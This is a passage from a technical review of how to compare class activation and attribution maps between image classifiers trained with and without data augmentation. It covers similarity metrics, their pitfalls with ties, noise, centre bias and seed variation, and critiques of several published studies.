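| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Dividing by nine cells gives 0.27 and 0.29, so by this measure B and C are almost equally far from A.

For Pearson correlation, first subtract each map's mean, which is 0.2 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.178 for C. Then multiply the results cell by cell and add them up:

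| Row | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.093 + 0 + 0.093 = 0.187 | 0.036 + 0 − 0.004 = 0.031 |
| Middle | 0 + 0.427 + 0 = 0.427 | 0 + 0.018 + 0 = 0.018 |
| Bottom | 0.093 + 0 + 0.093 = 0.187 | 0.036 + 0 − 0.004 = 0.031 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The formula divides each of these totals by the square root of the product of the two maps' summed squared deviations. The square roots are 1.13 and 0.82, which gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.10.

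For Spearman correlation, the ranks in A are 2.5, 6.5, 2.5 in the top row, 6.5, 9, 6.5 in the middle and 2.5, 6.5, 2.5 at the bottom. B has the same ranks, so its correlation with A is 1. The ranks in C are 3, 3, 7 in the top row, 3, 7, 9 in the middle and 3, 3, 7 at the bottom, and its correlation with A is 0.10.

SSIM uses a single window over the whole grid, with the usual constants for values between 0 and 1. Earth mover's distance measures the distance between grid cells in horizontal and vertical steps.

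| Measure | A and B (wider) | A and C (moved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Overlap of the single top cell | 1 | 0 |
| SSIM | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Histogram intersection | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence, with A as $p$ | 0.23 | Infinite |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.32 | 0.90 |

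Maps A and B are identical by Spearman correlation and top-cell overlap, but by mean absolute difference the widening is almost as large a change as the move. The choice of measure matters for augmentation because DeVries and Taylor designed Cutout to make networks use more of the image. If Cutout worked by turning maps like A into maps like B, a study that used only Spearman correlation would show no effect.

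Cosine similarity also depends on the background level. Adding 1 to every cell of A and C raises their cosine similarity from 0.35 to 0.95, although the pattern in each map is unchanged and their Pearson correlation stays at 0.10.

The KL divergence is infinite because three cells are positive in A and zero in C. Software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid this, but the result then depends largely on the constant. The divergence is 11.9 with a constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, a common default, and 2.2 with 0.001. Stefani and colleagues use a similarity based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem by comparing each map with the average of the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, that divergence is 0.08 for A and B and 0.54 for A and C.

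SSIM can be misleading in a similar way. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that its constants depend on the possible range of the input. If the software assumes values up to 255 but the maps only go up to 1, the constants dominate the calculation, and A and C score 0.997 instead of 0.10.

### Missed regions, false alarms and displacement

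The most detailed study of how these measures behave comes from research on eye movements. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight measures for scoring programs that predict where people look. They used 300 photographs and the eye movements of 39 people who viewed each one for two seconds. They blurred the points where people looked into a heatmap and used it as the correct answer.

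The effect of missed regions was tested by setting a random share of the correct map's above-average pixels to zero. The table shows how far each score then fell, as a percentage of the gap between a perfect score and the score of a uniform map.

| Above-average pixels removed | Earth mover's distance | Pearson | Histogram intersection | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 33% | 122% |
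| 50% | 3% | 30% | 61% | 270% |
| 75% | 17% | 50% | 82% | 391% |

Under KL divergence, a map that is correct at three quarters of these pixels scores worse than a uniform map. Earth mover's distance hardly changes, because the missing pixels are scattered and each gap can usually be filled from nearby. It would increase much more if a whole distant region were missing.

Bylinskii and colleagues found that false alarms (high values where people did not look) lower histogram intersection less than missed regions do. For example, removing half of a map's total leaves an intersection of 0.5 with the original, while adding half as much again in new places leaves 0.67. Pearson correlation treats the two kinds of error symmetrically, so a low score does not show which kind caused it.

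When the two maps come from two models, neither is ground truth, and a region missing from the augmented model's map is equally an extra region in the baseline's. Histogram intersection gives the same result in either order, but KL divergence does not. With the baseline as $p$, KL divergence penalises an augmented model mainly for dropping regions. To treat both maps equally, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend adding the divergences in both directions.

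Earth mover's distance differs most from the other measures in how it treats displacement. If the single peak in a row of seven cells moves by either two cells or six, Pearson correlation is −0.17 and the overlap of the top cell is 0 in both cases, but the earth mover's distance is 2 or 6. This sensitivity has a drawback when an image has several important regions. Bylinskii and colleagues found that earth mover's distance scores a map that peaks somewhere between the regions as better than one that marks only some of them, while the other measures do the reverse.

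They also describe it as the slowest of the eight to compute, and they shrink their maps to 1/32 of their size before computing it. This is a minor problem for class activation maps, because the calculation can use the original coarse grid instead of the enlarged map.

### How far the measures agree in practice

The 3 × 3 maps were chosen to produce conflicting results. On real maps, the measures often rank pairs by similarity in the same order, even when they give very different values.

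Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared Grad-CAM maps from five networks before and after quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits. The pictures showed pizza or steak in one dataset and bikes or bicycles in the other. These are the average similarities for 8-bit weights:

| Network | Pearson | SSIM | Top-20% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
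| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.881 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.641 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.571 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.639 | 0.473 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order. But for ResNet18 the same maps score 0.88 or 0.64 depending on the formula, so a similarity of 0.64 means little without the name of the measure. These scores are averages, and similarity varied a lot between pictures. The standard deviation of the Pearson correlation was 0.16 for ResNet18 and 0.29 for EfficientNet-B0.

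*COSE*, by Daroya, Sun and Maji, compared SSIM with Spearman correlation on a larger scale. The COSE score rates attribution methods on whether their maps stay similar when an alteration to the picture leaves the prediction unchanged, and whether the maps change when the model changes. The tests covered seven attribution methods, eleven pretrained networks, five image collections and thirteen alterations, such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness. The two measures gave "very similar results", according to the supplement.

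| Attribution method | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 62.91% |
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% |

COSE scores calculated with SSIM and Spearman differ by less than two percentage points for five of the methods, but by 13 points for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM comes first with either measure, which was the conclusion Daroya and colleagues cared about, but these scores don't show that the two measures are interchangeable for Grad-CAM maps. COSE may also hide disagreement between the measures. High similarity raises one half of the score and lowers the other, so a measure that gives higher values everywhere could still produce much the same total.

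The measures are less likely to agree when the maps differ in shape. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked eye-movement models by each measure and found rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between five of the measures, including Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and earth mover's distance. The rankings agreed much better after the models had been tuned for blur, scale and how much they favour the centre. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) also found that the best map for one measure differs in shape from the best map for another, and that the measures ranked the models very inconsistently when applied to their original maps. If an augmentation makes maps wider or narrower, the results will therefore probably depend on the measure.

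### Ties and flat regions

Many cells in a Grad-CAM map are exactly zero after the ReLU, and each measure handles these ties differently.

A window where both maps are zero has an SSIM of 1, the maximum, because only the constants remain in the formula. If 70 per cent of the windows are zero in both maps and the rest average 0.2, the overall SSIM is 0.76, and much of that score comes from regions where neither map shows evidence for the class.

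Spearman correlation is stable when background cells are exactly tied, but not when they are almost tied. For example, suppose the four corner zeros of map A become 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 in one copy, and the same values in reverse order in another. The Pearson correlation between the copies is still 1.00 to two decimal places, but the Spearman correlation drops to 0.82.

Top-k overlap needs an explicit rule for ties. Four cells share the second-highest value in map A, and three share it in map C. If the software picks exactly two cells from each map, the overlap can be 0, 0.33 or 1, depending on which tied cells it picks. Dorneles and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice by keeping every pixel at or above the percentile value, so their "top 20 per cent" can contain more than 20 per cent of the pixels.

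This rule can fail badly on sparse maps. Suppose two 7 × 7 maps each have five positive cells. The top 20 per cent of each map should be about ten cells, but only five are positive, so the percentile value is zero and every cell passes. The overlap is then 1, even if the maps have no positive cells in common. Restricting the selection to positive cells guards against this, as does reporting how many cells each map contributed.

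### Why overlap usually falls as k shrinks

At k = 100 per cent, both sets contain every pixel, so the overlap is always 1. The overlap usually falls as k decreases, partly because a fixed shift between the maps matters more when the regions are smaller. If the top pixels form a square of side $s$ in each 224 × 224 map, and one square is shifted sideways by $d$, the overlap is $(s-d)/(s+d)$. A shift of one cell in a 7 × 7 grid gives $d = 32$ pixels.

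| Top pixels kept | Side of the square | Overlap after a 32-pixel shift | Overlap of two random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 pixels | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 71 pixels | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 50 pixels | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The shift is the same in each row, but it has a larger effect on a smaller square. The other reason, shown in the last column, is that the overlap expected by chance also shrinks with k. Two random selections that each cover a share $a$ of the picture have an overlap of about $a/(2-a)$.

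Dorneles and colleagues found that, for all seven augmentations, overlap with the baseline fell as the comparison narrowed from the top 20 to the top 10 to the top 5 per cent. They took this as confirmation that the models disagree about the most important regions, but it is weak evidence because a small shift of the whole map would produce the same pattern. Overlap can also rise as the percentage shrinks, if two maps share a sharp peak but differ around it.

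A larger input makes it more likely that two maps will overlap somewhere by chance, but it does not by itself raise their average score. Two random selections of 10 per cent of the values will share, on average, 10 per cent of their selected values, whether the input has 3,072 values or 64. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images than on small tables of data, because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 of its 3,072 values, and two random selections of that size will almost certainly share some.

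### Low similarity can come from noise

Two maps can also differ because one or both are noisy. Binder and colleagues show this for a common test of attribution methods, which randomizes the weights in a network's later layers and checks that the map changes. The test often uses SSIM, and a low value counts as a pass. They prove that, for patches with fixed means and no negative covariance, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent random noise. A method that produced only noise would therefore do very well on the test. They show that the same problem affects several other measures.

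If two maps each contain the same pattern plus independent noise with the same variance as the pattern, their Pearson correlation is about 0.5. An augmentation that made maps noisier would therefore lower their similarity to the baseline model's maps, even if both models relied on the same parts of the image.

### High similarity between unrelated maps

Two maps can have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 even if they come from different pictures, such as one of a cat and one of a lorry. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so maps of unrelated photographs often have high values in the same place.

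Bylinskii and colleagues measured this centre bias in their eye-movement data by scoring several simple predictions against the correct maps:

| Prediction | Pearson | Histogram intersection | KL divergence | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 6.35 |
| The heatmap of another, randomly chosen picture | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| A blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
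| The eye movements of one viewer | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | 3.48 |

A heatmap from the wrong picture still had a correlation of 0.20 with the correct heatmap. Under histogram intersection, a central blob that was the same for every picture scored higher than the eye movements of a real viewer. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for judging whether a similarity is high.

Comparing maps of different pictures gives a better one. For $n$ test pictures, take the baseline's map of picture $i$ and the augmented model's map of some other picture $\pi(i)$, and average the similarity $s$ over all the pairs:

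$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(P^{(i)},\, Q^{(\pi(i))}\big)$$

This shuffled-image floor is the similarity that remains when the two maps come from different images. It includes the effects of centre bias and the typical width of each model's maps. Shuffling only among images of the same class gives a stricter floor, since objects such as ships may tend to sit in the same part of the frame. The figures in the table come from eye movements, so a study of class activation maps needs its own.

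The floor needs to be calculated separately for each augmentation, because accounting for it can change which augmented model looks closest to the baseline. Suppose one augmented model has an average Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the baseline and a floor of 0.20, while another has 0.55 and a floor of 0.30. The first is 0.30 above its floor and the second only 0.25, and the second model's higher correlation may just reflect wider or more central maps. The floor shows how much agreement to expect from unrelated pictures, but finding how much to expect from two models with the same training recipe requires retraining.

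## Studies that compare the maps of augmented and unaugmented models directly

Few researchers have trained the same network with and without an augmentation and then measured how much its maps changed. Tang, Sharma and Zhang made an early attempt in *Explaining the Effect of Data Augmentation on Image Classification Tasks* (2020). They trained a small convolutional network on part of MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits. Their five augmentations were random cropping, Gaussian blur, random scaling, distortion and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations* (2023), they found no correlation between a model's test accuracy and its map scores, which were a correlation coefficient and a KL divergence.

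That null result is weak. Dorneles and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained only one model for each augmentation, so random variation in training could have affected every score. With five models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Seven augmentations against one baseline

Dorneles and colleagues aimed to improve on this by using colour photographs, more measures and repeated training. They used the CIFAR-10 dataset and chose EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, over ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 for its balance of speed and accuracy. They trained on 45,000 pictures, used another 5,000 to choose the best version of each model, and made maps for the 10,000 test pictures.

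The seven augmentations were affine transforms, CutMix, colour jitter, elastic transforms, equalisation, Gaussian blur and random cropping. For each one, the researchers added an altered copy of every training image to the originals and trained three models with different random seeds. They trained the baseline once, on the originals alone. Every model trained for 30 epochs, or passes through its training set.

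They also tried to remove other causes of difference by starting every model from the same initial weights and presenting the source pictures in the same order for every augmentation. But two networks with the same initial weights diverge as soon as they train on different batches, and later updates can widen the gap, so sharing the initial weights holds one random factor constant without removing its effects.

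They made each Grad-CAM map for the model's own predicted class. Seven of their eight measures compare an augmented model's map with the baseline's: mean absolute difference, mean squared difference, Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, and the overlap of the top 20, 10 and 5 per cent of pixels. The eighth is the KL divergence between the two models' class probabilities, which doesn't use the maps. They averaged each score over the three runs.

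### Similar predictions, different maps

All seven augmentations raised accuracy above the baseline, affine transforms the most. The maps changed a good deal. For every augmentation, the median Pearson and Spearman correlations with the baseline maps were below 0.5, and many pictures had negative correlations. Dorneles and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the augmented map falls where the baseline's rises. A negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reversed what it uses, since two smooth peaks on opposite sides of a picture also give one. The maps also overlapped less with the baseline's as the comparison narrowed to the highest-valued pixels.

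More surprisingly, the distributions of scores looked nearly the same for all seven augmentations on every measure, even though blurring a picture is very different from pasting part of another picture into it.

One explanation is that all seven augmentations change the maps by about the same amount. Another is that none of them changes the maps much, and the scores mostly reflect how far any newly trained network ends up from this particular baseline. There was only one baseline run, and a second would help to separate these explanations. If the two baselines also had a median Pearson correlation just under 0.5, the scores would be no evidence that augmentation affects the maps, but if their median were 0.9, the evidence would be strong.

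The models that Dorneles and colleagues already had could provide a partial substitute. With three runs for each of seven augmentations, there are 21 pairs of models trained with the same augmentation and 189 pairs trained with different ones. If the maps were clearly more similar within the same-augmentation pairs, augmentation would be affecting the maps. This test needs no further training, though it would probably understate seed noise if the runs share their initial weights and image order. The published scores can't be used for it because they are averages over the three runs.

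The models' predictions were closer than their maps. Most of the divergences between class probabilities lay between 0 and 1, which Dorneles and colleagues read as a sign that the augmented models' predictions do not differ much from the baseline's. The range alone does not show close agreement, although most of the values were also bunched together. If one model is certain that a picture shows a cat, a divergence of 1 means that the other gives "cat" a probability of only 37 per cent, while a divergence of 0.05 means that it gives 95 per cent.

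They suggest that the layers after the last convolution turn different maps into similar probabilities. In EfficientNet-B0, those layers are mainly global average pooling and one linear layer, so a peak in the map can move without changing the logit, as in the worked example with two tiny networks.

### Possible groups of augmentations

Since the overall distributions hardly differed, Dorneles and colleagues compared the augmentations picture by picture. For example, they correlated the 10,000 scores for blur with the 10,000 scores for elastic transforms. A high correlation means that the two augmentations tend to depart from the baseline on the same pictures, though not necessarily in the same direction.

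Seven augmentations make 21 pairs. The correlations for mean absolute difference ranged only from 0.58 to 0.67, and most of those for the overlap of the top 5 per cent of pixels were 0.5 or lower. Dorneles and colleagues looked for a pattern by listing the four strongest and four weakest pairs on each of the eight measures and counting how often each pair appeared.

| Pair | List | Appearances out of 8 |
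|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur and elastic | Strongest | 7 |
| CutMix and affine | Strongest | 6 |
| Colour jitter and affine | Strongest | 6 |
| CutMix and colour jitter | Strongest | 5 |
| Gaussian blur and CutMix | Weakest | 8 |
| CutMix and equalisation | Weakest | 7 |
| Affine and equalisation | Weakest | 5 |

They propose that CutMix, affine transforms and colour jitter form one group, that blur and elastic transforms form another, and that equalisation may stand alone. The counts for the strongest pairs come from their text, but their table of those pairs has no count above 6. For blur and equalisation, one of the weakest pairs, the count is 3 in the text and 2 in the table. These inconsistencies don't change the broad pattern.

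Counts of 7 and 8 are well above the average of about 1.5 times that each pair would appear in a list if the rankings were random, but the eight measures are far from independent. One test picture had the highest average Pearson correlation and the highest average overlap at both 10 and 5 per cent, and another had the largest average difference by both the absolute and the squared measure. A chance resemblance between two sets of models would therefore be counted several times.

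The differences between pairs are also small, as Dorneles and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error of a correlation near 0.6 is only about 0.006, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.67 is probably real for these 22 networks. But testing more pictures would not show whether the gap would remain if the networks were retrained.

The groups are also hard to explain by what the augmentations do. Affine and elastic transforms both move pixels, but they fall in different groups. So do colour jitter and equalisation, which both change colours. There may still be a reason for the grouping.

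### Correlations from a shared baseline

A more basic problem with these correlations is that every score for a given picture uses the same baseline map. If chance in training gave the baseline an odd map for one picture, all seven augmentations will score badly on that picture. Their scores will therefore correlate even if the augmented models have nothing in common.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that augmentation does nothing, and that each model's value at a cell is a pattern $m$ common to all models plus its own independent noise. For the baseline and two augmented models,

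$$b = m + e_0, \qquad a_1 = m + e_1, \qquad a_2 = m + e_2$$

where each $e$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the baseline removes the pattern and leaves

$$a_1 - b = e_1 - e_0, \qquad a_2 - b = e_2 - e_0$$

Both differences contain $e_0$. Each has variance $2\sigma^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2$, so their correlation is 0.5. For normal variables like these, squaring the variables also squares their correlation. The mean squared differences for the two augmentations therefore have a correlation of 0.25 across pictures, even though augmentation has no effect.

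Averaging over several runs makes this worse, because it reduces the augmented models' noise but leaves the baseline's noise untouched. If single runs correlate at $r$, averages of $n$ runs correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.25$ and three runs, this gives 0.5. If the cells are independent, the corresponding values for mean absolute difference are about 0.22 for single runs and 0.46 for averages of three.

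Dorneles and colleagues report correlations of 0.58 to 0.67 for mean absolute difference and describe those for mean squared difference as similar. The model is only approximate, because real maps are not normally distributed, but it accounts for much of the correlation they found. The rest could come from differences between photographs. Some probably produce unstable maps in any network and others stable ones, which would raise the correlations further without any shared effect of augmentation.

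The high correlations between the class-probability divergences have the same weakness, because an image that only the baseline misclassifies will produce a large divergence for all seven augmentations.

The shared baseline should add a similar amount to every pair's correlation, so it doesn't explain why blur correlates more strongly with elastic transforms than with CutMix. But because of it, a correlation of 0.6 isn't evidence that two augmentations have similar effects. Training a separate baseline for each augmentation would remove the shared noise. Another remedy is to compare the augmented models' maps with one another, which Dorneles and colleagues list as future work.

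### Unequal training and unclear recipes

The augmented models also had more training. Their training sets contained 90,000 pictures, compared with 45,000 for the baseline. All the models ran for 30 epochs with batches of 32, so an augmented model went through about 84,000 weight updates and the baseline about 42,000. Adding exact copies of the original pictures would also have doubled the number of updates. The difference in updates between the final models may be larger or smaller, because Dorneles and colleagues kept each model's weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

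The amount of training can change maps even when the augmentation stays the same. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet for 30 to 300 epochs, with different versions of random cropping. Models trained for longer had sparser attribution maps, with importance concentrated in fewer places. The choice of crop sizes did not affect this.

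In one set of models, reducing the smallest permitted crop from 25 to 2.5 per cent of the picture lowered accuracy from 69.67 to 67.08 per cent after 30 epochs but raised it from 78.86 to 79.80 per cent after 300. So an augmentation can affect accuracy and leave at least one property of the maps unchanged. Chou trained three models with different seeds for each setting, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the main experiments used Mixup and other augmentations throughout, so they compare different strengths of cropping in models that were already heavily augmented. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 might also behave differently.

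A fair baseline for the CIFAR-10 experiment would be trained on two unaltered copies of each picture per epoch, to match the augmented models' number of updates. The comparison would still test only mild augmentation, because half of the augmented models' training pictures were unaltered, whereas many training recipes randomly alter a picture every time it appears.

The names of augmentations can also mislead. The "CutMix" in the CIFAR-10 experiment keeps a single label, so all seven augmentations leave labels unchanged and the experiment does not test label mixing. Similarly, Chou found that the standard TensorFlow version of random cropping draws small crops more often than the PyTorch version with the same settings. After 30 epochs with the 2.5 per cent limit, the two versions gave accuracies of 64.59 and 67.08 per cent.

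Dorneles and colleagues say that they could not clearly show what any individual augmentation does with their methods, and that their measures may miss some important aspect of the maps. They also say the effect of augmentation may be harder to measure than that of other parts of training. They tested only CIFAR-10 and did not check its pictures for biases. Their main contribution is the procedure, which others can repeat with better controls.

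### Mixup and CutMix

A simpler approach is to calculate one number for each model's maps and compare those numbers. Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) did this for Mixup and CutMix in *FMix*. They suspected that Mixup, unlike CutMix, stops a network from learning details specific to individual pictures.

Their first evidence came from variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct pictures without labels. The researchers estimated how much information the compressed versions kept about CIFAR-10 test pictures. The estimate was 78.05 for ordinary training, 70.38 for Mixup and 83.17 for CutMix.

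To see whether classifiers showed a similar contrast, they added up all the values in each Grad-CAM map and averaged the totals over the CIFAR-10 test set. They trained five networks of the same design for each regime:

| Regime | Average total of the Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 146 ± 5 |
| Mixup | 162 ± 3 |
| CutMix | 131 ± 6 |

If the margins are standard deviations over the five runs, as they are elsewhere in the paper, Mixup is about six standard errors above the baseline and CutMix about four below it. This is much better evidence that the differences aren't seed noise than a comparison with a single baseline run would be. Both augmentations mix labels, but they moved the total in opposite directions, so label mixing alone can't explain the results.

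Harris and colleagues conclude from the map totals that more of the early features contribute to a Mixup model's decisions, but this is uncertain because a total doesn't show which features contributed. If each map is scaled to a peak of 1, a higher total means that the map is broader or has a higher background. If the maps are unscaled, it can mean larger values everywhere. The highlighted region could also move from a cat's face to the sofa behind it without changing the total.

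Uddin and colleagues compared the maps' locations only by eye. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each augmentation, whereas the heatmaps in the CutMix paper all came from one network. On example pictures that had not been altered, they judged that the SaliencyMix model's maps were focused most precisely on the object.

They also made maps for altered pictures containing a golden retriever and a tiger cat. They concluded that the CutMix and SaliencyMix models located both animals, while the Mixup model had trouble doing so and the blank region hurt the Cutout model's performance. However, each model received a picture altered by the method used to train it. The Mixup model received a blend of two photographs and the CutMix model received two sharp pieces, so the maps may differ because of the inputs as well as the training.

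A handful of examples from one model per regime can't show a general pattern, and Uddin and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with a negative judgment of Mixup. They used the trained networks as starting points for an object detector and measured its mean average precision, which is higher when the detector finds objects in the right places. The averages over three runs were 76.71 for the baseline, 77.17 for Cutout, 77.98 for Mixup, 78.31 for CutMix and 78.48 for SaliencyMix. Mixup was closer to CutMix than to the baseline. Fine-tuning may have repaired some faults, but any confusion in the heatmaps did not make Mixup a poor starting point for locating objects.

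### Whether maps follow a changed picture

If a model still predicts "dog" after someone slightly rotates a photograph of a dog, its map should rotate too, while only brightening the photograph should leave the map where it was. Tětková and Hansen tested this in networks trained with different amounts of augmentation. They compared each map with another from the same model, so they used no baseline map.

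They took 500 ImageNet pictures, kept those the model classified correctly, and altered them in six ways: brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scaling and shifting. For a rotated picture, they compared the new map with a rotated copy of the original map. Their score divides the stability of the map by the stability of the predicted probability, so a value below 1 means the map is less stable than the prediction.

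For ResNet-50 trained with full augmentation, the scores ranged from 0.126 to 0.819 for rotation and from 0.330 to 1.005 for brightness, depending on the attribution method. In most cases the prediction was more stable than its explanation. Limiting the augmentation made a negligible difference, and Tětková and Hansen conclude that training with augmentation doesn't solve the problem.

The two regimes differed little, though. The full version added TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each picture, to a recipe that already had random crops, flips and erasing. The training commands also turned on Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing for both ResNet-50 models, whose accuracies were 80.28 and 79.89 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that one more augmentation had little effect on map stability in an already heavily augmented model, but it can't show what would happen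 without augmentation.

The study tested gradients, several variations on them and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network. It did not test class activation maps, which are much coarser than the maps these methods produce. The largest shift in the test was 6 per cent of the picture's width, less than half a cell in a 7 × 7 class activation map, so a Grad-CAM map might seem stable under such a shift simply because it is coarse.

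### A comparison of labels and captions

A study of pretraining, rather than augmentation, has several of the controls that the augmentation studies lack. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared two ways of training a vision transformer on the CUB collection of bird photographs. One version first learned to name the species, and the other first learned to produce captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak". Both were then trained to name the species under the same settings, and they reached similar final accuracies of 85.7 and 84.7 per cent.

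Instead of comparing one model's map with the other's, Kibria and Lafond scored each map against the marked outline and body parts of the bird. They also covered parts of the picture in the order given by the map and recorded the model's confidence. They used two methods based on the transformer's attention weights and trained with three random seeds. These are the results for the method that also uses gradients:

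| Measure | Labels first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the background | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Emphasis on marked parts, relative to the rest of the bird | 1.134 | 1.225 |
| Earth mover's distance from the marked parts | 0.148 | 0.144 |
| Average confidence, covering the highest cells first | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Average confidence, covering the lowest cells first | 0.772 | 0.705 |

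The model first trained on captions had less of its map on the background and more on the marked parts. Its background share was lower for every seed and with both attribution methods. The share was also lower on a set of pet photographs and in a larger transformer, although with one method the transformer's share fell only from 0.687 to 0.680. No map is the reference for another, so an unusual run of one model can't distort the other's scores.

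The covering test is harder to interpret. The caption-trained model lost confidence faster when Kibria and Lafond covered the highest cells, which they take as a sign that it depends more on the regions in its map. But its confidence also fell more when they covered the lowest cells, so it may just be less robust to occlusion, or both explanations may be partly right.

Their p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁸, also exaggerate the evidence about training. The tests use 8,646 pairs (2,882 pictures for each of three seeds), but these come from only three training runs per regime. Even if all three runs show an effect in the same direction, a two-sided sign test on the runs gives a p-value of 0.25. The agreement across two picture collections and two network sizes is more persuasive than the p-values.

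The two regimes also differ in more than the type of supervision. The caption model had ten picture–caption pairs for each photograph, and the other model had five extra rounds of training on species classification. Training was similarly unequal in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and Kibria and Lafond matched only the second stage. A study applying their design to augmentation would need to use the same number of updates in every regime and run each regime enough times to measure how much the maps vary between seeds.

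## How much maps change when only the random seed changes

Two copies of a network trained on the same pictures with the same augmentation, but with different random seeds, will still give somewhat different maps for the same photograph. The seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training pictures and, where augmentation is random, the crops and patches the network receives. Networks trained with different augmentation usually differ in all of these ways too, so a difference between two regimes means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same regime. Dorneles and colleagues had only one baseline, so they could not measure the difference between runs for unaugmented training.

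### Thirty copies of one network

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured seed noise by training 30 copies of each network. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels. On Imagenette, the ResNet-18 copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4 to 89.1 per cent.

For each test picture, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

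$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio above 1 means that the pattern the copies share is larger than their typical departure from it. Even pure noise gives a little more than zero, about 0.18 with 30 copies, because 30 random maps never cancel completely.

Input gradients measure how fast the logit changes with each pixel. Across three network designs and both datasets, their signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.44 to 0.59, so the noise was roughly twice the signal. Grad-CAM had a much higher ratio and was the only one of the seven attribution methods tested to exceed 1.

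The ratio also gives a rough idea of how alike two single copies will be. Write their maps as $\mu + e_1$ and $\mu + e_2$, with independent deviations $e_1$ and $e_2$. The product of the two maps, summed over pixels, is on average $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and each map's squared length is on average $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Their cosine similarity is therefore about

$$\cos \approx \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

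The last column applies this formula to the final-layer ratios of Woerl and colleagues.

| Pictures | Network | Grad-CAM, final layer | Grad-CAM, earlier layer | Implied cosine, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.59 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Imagenette | VGG19 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18 | 2.36 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
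| Imagenette | ResNet-101 | 3.17 | 1.25 | 0.91 |

Maps without negative values could easily have a cosine similarity of 0.65 and a Pearson correlation below 0.5. Seed noise alone might therefore produce medians like those of Dorneles and colleagues, but the range in the table is wide, and the table does not include EfficientNet-B0.

The final-layer figures may also overstate how well the copies agree. A standard ResNet reduces a 128 × 128 picture to a 4 × 4 grid, and a map with 16 cells can vary in few ways. If the CIFAR-10 pictures were used at their native 32 × 32, the ResNets' final grid would be a single cell, and the ratio would measure only how closely the copies agreed on the map's strength. The Imagenette rows are safer to rely on.

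Even with final-layer Grad-CAM, Woerl and colleagues found copies whose maps of the same spaniel differed enough to suggest different interpretations. They searched for such cases by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Fixing the initial weights

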